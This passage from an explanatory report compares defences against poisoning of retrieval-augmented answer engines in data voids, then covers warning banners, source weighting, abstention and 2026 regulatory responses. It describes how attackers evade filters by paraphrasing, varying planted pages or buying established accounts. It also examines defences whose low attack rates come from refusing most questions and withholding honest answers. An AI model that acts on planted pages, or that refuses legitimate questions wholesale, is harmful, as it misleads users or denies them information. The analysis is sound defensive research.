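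Defences based on agreement do work on no-prior questions that the web covers well. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. Without documents, Mistral 7B answered 8% of these questions correctly and Llama 2 7B answered 2%. With ten Google results, one of them planted, the attacker's answer appeared in 80% of Mistral's responses and 76% of Llama's. RobustRAG's keyword method cut these rates to 15% and 11%. The models could answer few of these questions from memory, so most of the protection must have come from the genuine pages.

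For 38% of the RealtimeQA questions, the researchers could also prove that Mistral's answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote on one planted page. With five of the ten pages planted, they could not prove this for any question.

Zhou and colleagues compared the memory and voting methods on Natural Questions, using GPT-4o and five retrieved pages. The table shows how often the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded after they planted one or five pages in the collection.

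| Defence | One planted page | Five planted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 80% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 61% |
| Astute RAG | 6% | 24% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 1% |

The two methods that use memory did far better than the one that does not, and GPT-4o could answer 76% of these questions without documents. The short list of pages may also have hurt RobustRAG's results. If Zhou and colleagues kept its default threshold, it could not have filtered out the keywords from a single planted page among five.

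The right-hand column does not show a full information monopoly. In the setting Zhou and colleagues say they used throughout, the retriever returned on average only 48% of the five planted pages for Natural Questions.

### Looking for text that seems planted

Some filters check for signs that someone manufactured the text, not whether its claims are true. Attackers often generate several pages from the same prompt, so TrustRAG's first stage splits the retrieved pages into two groups by meaning and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike.

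Comparing pages works well against several similar planted pages but not against one. Zhou and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a filter finds most planted pages and flags few genuine ones. On Natural Questions, with one of the language models they used to compare pages, the score was 98.1 out of 100 with five planted pages and 3.0 with one. This is by design, because TrustRAG relies on its memory check to catch a lone planted page. Guerra and colleagues published one page per void, so a memory check would have had to catch it, but the model would have had no knowledge to check it against.

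An attacker can also weaken the filter by varying the planted pages. On HotpotQA, the filter cut similar planted pages from 98.6% of retrieved results to 1%. When the pages varied in style and reasoning, it cut them only from 87.6% to 50%. The full system still limited the attack to 18% of questions, but the filter contributed little, since the memory stage alone limited it to 22%.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) introduces RAGDefender, a faster filter that does not use a language model. For questions that a single page can answer, it divides the retrieved pages into two clusters and counts how many pages share the most important terms. If more than half do, it treats the larger cluster as planted; otherwise, it treats the smaller one as planted. It takes the size of that cluster, N, as its estimate of the number of planted pages and removes the N pages that most closely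 resemble others.

On Natural Questions, with four planted pages for every genuine one, RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG cut it only to 69%, as expected of a voting defence when planted pages outnumber genuine ones.

Kim and colleagues assume that the system retrieves at least one genuine page. This assumption matters because their filter always leaves something for the model to read. Both clusters contain at least one page, so N in their formula is always at least one and smaller than the total. If an attacker has an information monopoly, every page the filter leaves is planted. A single planted page among unrelated results also has a good chance of surviving the filter, because it may not resemble any of them.

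TRIS also groups pages by meaning, but keeps the largest cluster and drops the rest. In a data void, the largest cluster might consist of planted pages or of irrelevant ones. If it consists of irrelevant pages, the filter may drop the planted page, but it would be just as likely to drop an honest page on an equally obscure subject.

TRIS also removes pages whose first 20 or so words closely repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts do. Attackers can avoid this check by paraphrasing. On Natural Questions, an attacker who did so succeeded 32% of the time, or 15% with the memory check on. If the checks remove every page, TRIS logs a warning and gives the model the unfiltered set. If the filter caught every planted page in a data void, the model would therefore still receive them all.

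Other detectors look for text that differs from the rest of the collection. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tried several on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. One flagged rare words, and another documents whose meaning was far from the collection's average. Thornton reports that both separated planted documents from genuine ones almost perfectly on Wikipedia but did little better than chance on the security site. The planted documents used words such as "bypass" and "injection", which are unusual in an encyclopedia but ordinary on a security forum.

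The size of this contrast is uncertain. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and the comparison used only nine attacks per collection. The planted documents also contained harmful instructions, such as how to switch off a login check, instead of false facts. One of Thornton's figures doesn't fit the rest. On the security site, the rare-word detector found two-thirds of the planted documents with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is much better than chance.

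Still, the explanation is plausible and applies to data voids. A detector has no genuine pages about Ulvexa to learn what is normal from. If it were trained on supplement marketing in general, a page promoting Ulvexa would probably look typical. Measuring how natural the writing is does not help much either. Zhou and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and found that scores for genuine and planted documents overlapped considerably.

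Thornton had more success changing the search itself. Matching by exact words as well as by meaning cut retrieval of planted documents from 38% to 0% when the attacker had tuned them for meaning alone. When the attacker tuned them for both, the system retrieved them every time, although many also appeared for unrelated questions. In a void, a planted page can match on both words and meaning without any tuning, because it contains the invented name and is about the invented subject.

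### Does a misled model sound less sure?

If a model sounded hesitant whenever it relied on a bad page, users could treat its tone as a warning. The best evidence on this comes from a November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026). The thesis used LightRAG, an open-source framework that searches both text and an automatically built graph of facts, to answer questions about official UK building guidance, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

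With five false passages planted for each of 150 questions, the system gave the attacker's value in 33 cases. Poisoning reduced strict accuracy, the share of answered questions that the system got right, by 21.6 percentage points, but reduced the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points. Asking the model to rate its own confidence did not solve the problem, because the ratings also became a much poorer guide to whether an answer was correct.

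These results come from one system and one model, and the questions were not data voids. The collection contained the genuine regulations, which could have made the model hesitate. The model would be even less likely to hesitate in a data void.

Another part of the thesis comes closer to a data void. The experiment added invented notices announcing amendments to the building guidance, and the system repeated them in all 18 answers. Some of these answers still gave the correct measurement, so a test that checked only the measurement would have marked them as right.

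Astute RAG's confidence ratings have a related weakness because they rise when several passages agree. This was useful when four pages correctly named Jason Lee, but four planted pages about Ulvexa could produce the same high rating.

### What the published scores leave out

Attacks rarely succeed against most of these defences on questions that models can often answer without help. The table lists the main question collections and how well models did on them without documents.

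| Defence | Main test questions | Accuracy without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine), PopQA (long-tail entities) | 47%, 82%, 50% and 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| TrustRAG | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 38% to 80% across three models |
| RobustRAG | RealtimeQA (news), Natural Questions | 2% to 8% on RealtimeQA, 10% to 30% on Natural Questions |
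| RAGDefender | Includes Natural Questions and MS-MARCO | 70% to 80% for the models in the TrustRAG tests |
| TRIS | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 38% to 80% for the models in the TrustRAG tests |

An average attack success rate over such questions can hide a much higher rate on the ones the model cannot answer. With TrustRAG, for example, the attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 9% of Natural Questions. Without documents, the model answered 70% of them correctly. If every successful attack fell on the questions it got wrong, the success rate on those would be 30%. The real rate could be anywhere below that, because the results do not report the two groups separately.

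RealtimeQA is the only collection in the table made up of recent news, and the models' very low unaided scores suggest that they had no prior for most of its questions. But these questions were not data voids, because Google returned enough good pages for Llama 2 to answer 61% of them correctly when nobody had planted anything.

PopQA consists of questions about obscure subjects. Astute RAG raised Claude's accuracy on them from 36% with ordinary RAG to 44%, so it can help with such questions. But the retrieved pages came from ordinary web searches, and Wang and colleagues had not planted any false ones.

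Scoring is a further problem. Zhou and colleagues define a good defence as one that lowers the attack's success rate while keeping accuracy above a set level, so that a system cannot do well by refusing everything. This is sensible for Natural Questions, where every question has a known answer. When a question is about a product that does not exist, the best response would be to say that no reliable information is available, but a test that checks for a known answer would count that response as a failure.

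A low attack rate can also come from indiscriminate refusal. In He's thesis, one layer of the defence used a model to check whether the cited evidence supported, contradicted or was neutral towards each answer. Every configuration with this layer met the target for a low attack rate by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The layer also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when nobody had planted anything. In the main experiment, the checker returned only "neutral". The attack rate alone would not have shown that the system was refusing to answer without detecting any false claims.

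## What reduces the risk when there is nothing to check against?

A system that cannot check a claim can still use other evidence, such as the publishing site's record, or give a more cautious answer. Search companies faced this problem before answer engines existed, and Google responded by putting warning banners on some results pages.

### How well did Google's warning banners work?

Google used separate banners for results that matched the search poorly, results that were changing quickly, and results of doubtful quality. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Ronald Robertson and colleagues collected 1.4 million search queries that people had shared as links on social media. They ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

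About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poor matches. The low-quality banner appeared for only 301 queries in the first round and for none in the third. The researchers compared this with two other ways of counting low-quality data voids. One used the average reliability rating, from 0 to 1, of the sites on the results page. The other used a model they trained to recognise pages likely to carry the banner.

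| Share of queries | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google showed the low-quality banner | 0.021% | 0.015% | 0% |
| Average site rating was 0.5 or lower | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |
| The model predicted a banner with at least 90% confidence | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |

The banner was also inconsistent. Of the 301 queries that had it in the first round, 154 had lost it by the second, while 74 others had gained it. In June 2024, the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty queries produced the banner every time, 166 never did, and 90 did only sometimes.

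The low-quality banner stopped appearing in August 2024, although the average site rating had barely changed, from 0.782 in the first round to 0.792 in the third. Robertson and colleagues infer that Google may have discontinued it. Even before then, it never appeared on searches restricted to a particular website. Anyone could therefore share a link to a search for "covid vaccine detox" that returned only pages from Natural News, a site with a reliability rating of 0, and no banner would appear.

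The model flagged 29 to 58 times as many pages as Google did, but it is less clear how many of them were data voids. On test data, 92% of the pages it flagged had carried a banner, and it found 78% of all the pages that had. In a harder test, its 1,000 most confident predictions included 15 of the 74 queries that gained a banner in the second round, which is far better than chance. Neither test shows how many ordinary pages it would flag across all 1.4 million queries. A false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 14,000 mistakes, which is close to the total of about 16,000 pages the model flagged in the first round.

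The site ratings gave a similar total, which supports the conclusion that Google labelled very few of the voids. But the ratings did not always match Google's judgement of which pages were poor. Only 18% of the pages with a banner in the first round had an average rating of 0.5 or lower.

### Can reliable pages catch up?

A banner leaves the void open, whereas publishing reliable pages can close it. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, proposed a way to track this contest. They sort the search results by which side each page supports, then add up the inverse ranks for each side:

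E = Σ 1/rank(x)

A side whose pages rank first and fourth gets 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 points, while the other side, with pages ranked second and third, gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83.

Researchers used date-restricted Google searches to estimate what people would have seen each month when they searched for Nellie Ohr, a little-known woman whose name conspiracy theorists began promoting in mid-2017 to discredit the investigation into Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. Pages promoting the theory filled the results first. Debunking pages reached their highest score when mainstream outlets such as the New York Times covered the story, and the contest between the two sets of pages took about two years to settle.

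Mannino and colleagues then simulated the contest on Wikipedia. They created four data voids by removing pages linked to opposing subjects, such as rationalism and empiricism, and had a "disinformer" and a "mitigator" each restore one page per turn. The mitigator could choose pages at random, start with the most influential, or balance influence against effort. Starting with the most influential pages worked best 95% of the time in the first half of the simulation. The disinformer still ended up winning in three of the four voids, because a good strategy could not make up for weaker pages.

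The simulation partly assumes that influential pages have an advantage, because influence makes up half of a page's search score. It also lets both sides start at the same time, whereas in a real data void the mitigator usually starts late and first has to discover which term the attacker is using. Even so, one early article on a prominent site may do more good than many later ones on obscure sites.

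### Weighing a site's age and record

An answer engine can also favour sites with a good record, without having to judge the claim itself. *AuthRank* (2025) proposes this for reports about cyber threats, because completely new information is hard to verify and attackers can imitate the style of genuine reports. It suggests using PageRank, which scores pages by the links they receive from other pages.

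*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simpler method that multiplies a document's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. In a test with 120 health documents, it retrieved fewer adversarial ones.

The method may fail in a data void. Suppose, for example, that a planted page scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for reliability, while a genuine page scores 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each page's scores gives 0.27 for the planted page and 0.54 for the genuine one, so the genuine page ranks first. Without the genuine page, the planted page ranks first despite its low reliability. To reject it, the system would need a minimum score for using any page, which would also exclude genuine pages from new or obscure sites.

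*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested reordering search results by source type as a defense for product recommendations. The researchers saved real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand in the first three pages with an invented one. Moving professionally edited pages to the top and user-written pages to the bottom reduced the share of answers recommending the invented brand from 50.4% to 42.1% across six models. This may understate the benefit, because if the attack was the same as in the paper's main test, the reordering also moved up some edited pages that contained the invented brand.

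An attacker's obvious response is to publish on a site that already has a good reputation. Liu and colleagues found that 20 websites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, depending on the answer engine. Of the 22 publishing platforms they examined, 18 reviewed new posts within minutes or had no visible review delay.

They also paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the provider had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts with existing posting histories. Doubao cited one of the posts within the next hour. An attacker can therefore buy access to an established account as well as to an established site.

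A system could look for signs of poisoning, such as an account that suddenly changes subject or near-identical posts on several platforms at once. Liu and colleagues suggest both but have not tested them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Counting independent sources

Users could judge an answer better if they knew how many independent sources supported it. Guerra and colleagues recommend flagging claims with little support without dismissing legitimate content on topics that few people have written about. An answer about Ulvexa might include a note that all three pages about it appeared in the same week and share much of their wording.

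A strict rule requiring several sources can remove many legitimate answers. Luo and Chen tested a filter that removed any recommended brand appearing in fewer than four of the ten retrieved pages. It caught 90% of the invented brands but also removed an average of 63% of the legitimate recommendations. The filter's task was unusually easy because the attack had altered only three pages, and an attacker who knew the rule would publish a fourth.

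Showing the number of sources is less restrictive than filtering, since the user still gets the answer. But the count is useful only if the sources are independent, and a system cannot easily tell who is behind a page. A system that counted platforms would treat the GEO provider's 13 posts as five sources. Grouping pages by wording and publication time might reduce the count to one, but an attacker could rewrite the posts and spread them over several weeks. Grouping would also undercount honest reports published around the same time, such as several local papers covering the same fire.

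Asking the model to look for agreement between sources may not work either. Luo and Chen told 12 models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and give more weight to brands that several sources supported. The share of answers containing the invented brand rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen suggest the instruction made models consider a name they would otherwise have ignored.

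However, their scoring looked only for the brand's name, so it would count even an answer that warned against the brand. They checked for such warnings in the main test and found almost none, but they did not check the answers written under the cautious instruction. It is therefore uncertain how much the instruction backfired, though the result is still a reason to test such instructions before relying on them.

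### Saying that only one source was found

An answer engine could also tell users when it finds only one source. Answer engines can do this today but often don't. Only about a quarter of the answers that cited or used Guerra and colleagues' planted pages carried any warning.

The notice would be more useful if it described the evidence. "The only page I found belongs to the company selling this product" gives the parent asking about Ulvexa a specific reason to be careful, while "Information may be inaccurate" applies to every answer. The system can also write this more specific warning without knowing whether the claim is false.

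The main drawback of warnings is that people stop paying attention to those they see often. Guerra and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated warnings cause this fatigue and that generic warnings do little to correct beliefs. Robertson and colleagues mention evidence that labelling sources as having an unknown reputation can slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. For example, a small museum's website that is the only source for the museum's opening hours would get the same warning as a page about a hoax supplement.

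An attacker can avoid a single-source notice by publishing a second page, so the notice is most useful against careless attackers and against false claims that nobody planted.

### What does declining to answer cost?

Refusing to answer is the most cautious option, but it can overlap with giving a warning. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. By this definition, "I found one seller's page and cannot confirm that the product is safe" is an abstention, even though it gives the user some information.

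The following example uses invented numbers to show what users lose when an answer engine refuses outright to answer. Suppose the engine receives 1,000 questions with very few sources. Twenty have planted answers, and the other 980 have honest ones about subjects such as new firms, small places and minority views. The third row assumes a detector that catches 80% of the planted answers and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones.

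| What the answer engine does | Planted answers that reach users | Honest answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses every question | 0 | 980 |
| Refuses only the questions the detector flags | 4 | 98 |
| Answers every question with a notice about thin sources | 20, each with a notice | 0 |

Refusing everything withholds 49 honest answers for every falsehood it blocks. That is worthwhile only if the average planted answer does more than 49 times as much harm as the average honest answer does good. This could easily be true of questions about a child's medicine, but probably not of questions about a café's opening hours. It would therefore be better to refuse thinly sourced questions only when a mistake could do serious harm.

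The detector in the third row withholds only about six honest answers for each falsehood it blocks, but that figure is probably too optimistic for a data void, where there are few genuine pages to compare with. Abstention based on the model's own confidence has problems too. According to *Twin Worlds* (2026), even large models often fail to abstain when they should, partly because developers mainly train them to score well on benchmarks. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) cautions that abstention does not eliminate factual errors and that confidence estimates can be biased.

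Refusals would also hurt some businesses more than others. In Luo and Chen's main test, models recommended the invented brand in 82% of answers about restaurants but only 23% of answers about phones and computers. Luo and Chen found that models were more vulnerable in markets where the models disagreed about which real brands to recommend. A system that refused wherever it was most vulnerable would still recommend well-known phone makers but stop recommending local restaurants, many of which are small businesses.

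An attacker who wants to be recommended can respond by publishing enough pages that the subject no longer looks thinly sourced. One who wants to harm a small competitor could instead publish suspicious pages about the firm until a cautious system refuses to discuss it.

### Waiting before acting on the answer

Some harm happens only when a person or an AI agent acts on the answer, for example by paying a shop or calling a phone number. A system can report a claim without acting on it. The best evidence comes from *Poisoned Playbooks*, where verification prompting led security agents to base their plans on source code instead of claims they could not check.

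For consumers, the equivalent is to use a channel the attacker doesn't control. An answer engine that finds an airline's support number on only one unfamiliar page could send the user to the airline's own website or app. A shopping agent could ask its owner to approve an unfamiliar shop before paying.

This slows the user down, which matters to someone trying to rebook a flight tonight. It also means honest new shops lose some sales. If an agent asks for approval too often, its owner may start approving everything without looking.

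Waiting can also be risky. If a false write-up describes a dangerous software flaw as harmless, an agent that postpones every decision will leave the flaw unrepaired, as the attacker wanted. The agent should postpone only the decision to dismiss the flaw, and treat it as dangerous in the meantime.

Attackers can adapt by making a decision seem urgent or by supplying the confirmation themselves, for example with a fake support page that lists the same false number, so the confirmation has to come from a source the attacker could not easily have written to, such as the back of a bank card.

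### Who would fill the void, and how quickly?

Reliable coverage helps everyone who searches for a term, whichever answer engine they use. It corrected most chatbots' answers about the Apollo-9 wristband soon after the CCTV broadcast. But somebody has to notice the void, know the right answer and have a reason to publish it.

For a major news event, reporters will do this as part of their job, but an attacker can still publish first, as far-right groups did after the Sutherland Springs shooting. The GEO provider that Liu and colleagues hired published its posts in less than half an hour, which is hardly enough time for a reporter to confirm a suspect's name.

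Public bodies and community organisations may be better placed to fill gaps that affect particular groups. *Datavoidant* (2022), which presents an AI system for addressing political data voids on social media, cites a study of underrepresented communities early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People in those communities looked for health information on social media, where disinformation that undermined confidence in vaccines filled the gaps. Health agencies could have predicted many of these people's questions, even if the agencies did not yet have all the answers.

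Companies can also predict some customer questions and publish the answers in advance. An airline could publish a page stating that it has no separate phone number for name corrections, and a clothing brand could list the countries where it has no official shop. A retailer that closes could keep its website online with a notice saying so. These pages take little work to write, though Ahrefs' experiment with an invented brand suggests that answer engines may still use a false article from another site instead.

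Nobody can do the same for invented names. Ulvexa is one of about 309 million possible six-letter strings, and even if only a tiny fraction sound like supplements, there are too many to publish a warning about each one. An attacker could also use a longer name, so defenders can respond only after someone has used the name.

Responding to a false narrative may do more harm than good. An article about an obscure hoax can introduce it to new readers, and Germain suspected that coverage of his hot dog ranking had strengthened his position in chatbot answers. Mannino and colleagues also note that some false narratives don't spread far enough to justify the effort of answering them.

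A complete register of real products could help an answer engine spot fake ones without a list of every possible hoax. If a country requires sellers to register a type of medical product, the engine could look up a product's name in the register and treat its absence as evidence against the product. This would not work for subjects that have no complete register, such as news events, slang or scientific ideas.

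### What did companies and regulators do in 2026?

Google now defines search spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and quotes Google as saying it wanted to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search. The update added no new rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that break the policies.

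This gives Google a clear basis for removing a planted page or lowering its rank, but Google first has to detect the page. An ordinary-looking article about an unknown supplement may show none of the usual signs of spam. The policy covers only Google Search, so other answer engines could still use the page if they find it another way.

OpenAI and Perplexity responded in much more general terms. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers of all ten answer engines they tested. The providers of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google AI, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi acknowledged the report and indicated that it would be an important reference for future improvements, which does not commit them to any particular change. Guerra and colleagues reported a different problem to OpenAI: ChatGPT's web interface revealed its internal search queries, which could help an attacker work out what to write.

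Chinese authorities took a more public approach after CCTV's broadcast about Apollo-9. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*, reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation promised the next day to investigate the abuses shown in the programme and publish the results. The programme covered "poisoned" AI models, but Zhang does not link any of the local investigations he lists to them, and most of those he describes concern other matters, such as food safety, treatments sold to make teenagers taller and rental e-bikes. Luo and Chen add that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, addressed such poisoning in a 2026 enforcement campaign.

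Chinese regulators may not need a new law to act against the sellers. According to *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, published by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, most authorities and commentators think existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights already cover the sellers' practices. Rules for generative AI services also require providers to keep their output lawful and truthful, which could make a chatbot's operator partly responsible.

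Other measures were still proposals when GALA described them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had held meetings with more than 20 institutions about standards for AI safety and governance, including how to handle fake data and forged sources. Proposals included evaluating the credibility of GEO providers and adding clauses on AI data poisoning to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

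These laws are best suited to businesses that advertise openly, such as the company behind the Liqing program. They could raise the price of planted articles and discourage ordinary firms from buying them. They are less likely to stop the operators of fake call centres, who already break the law and may be in another country.
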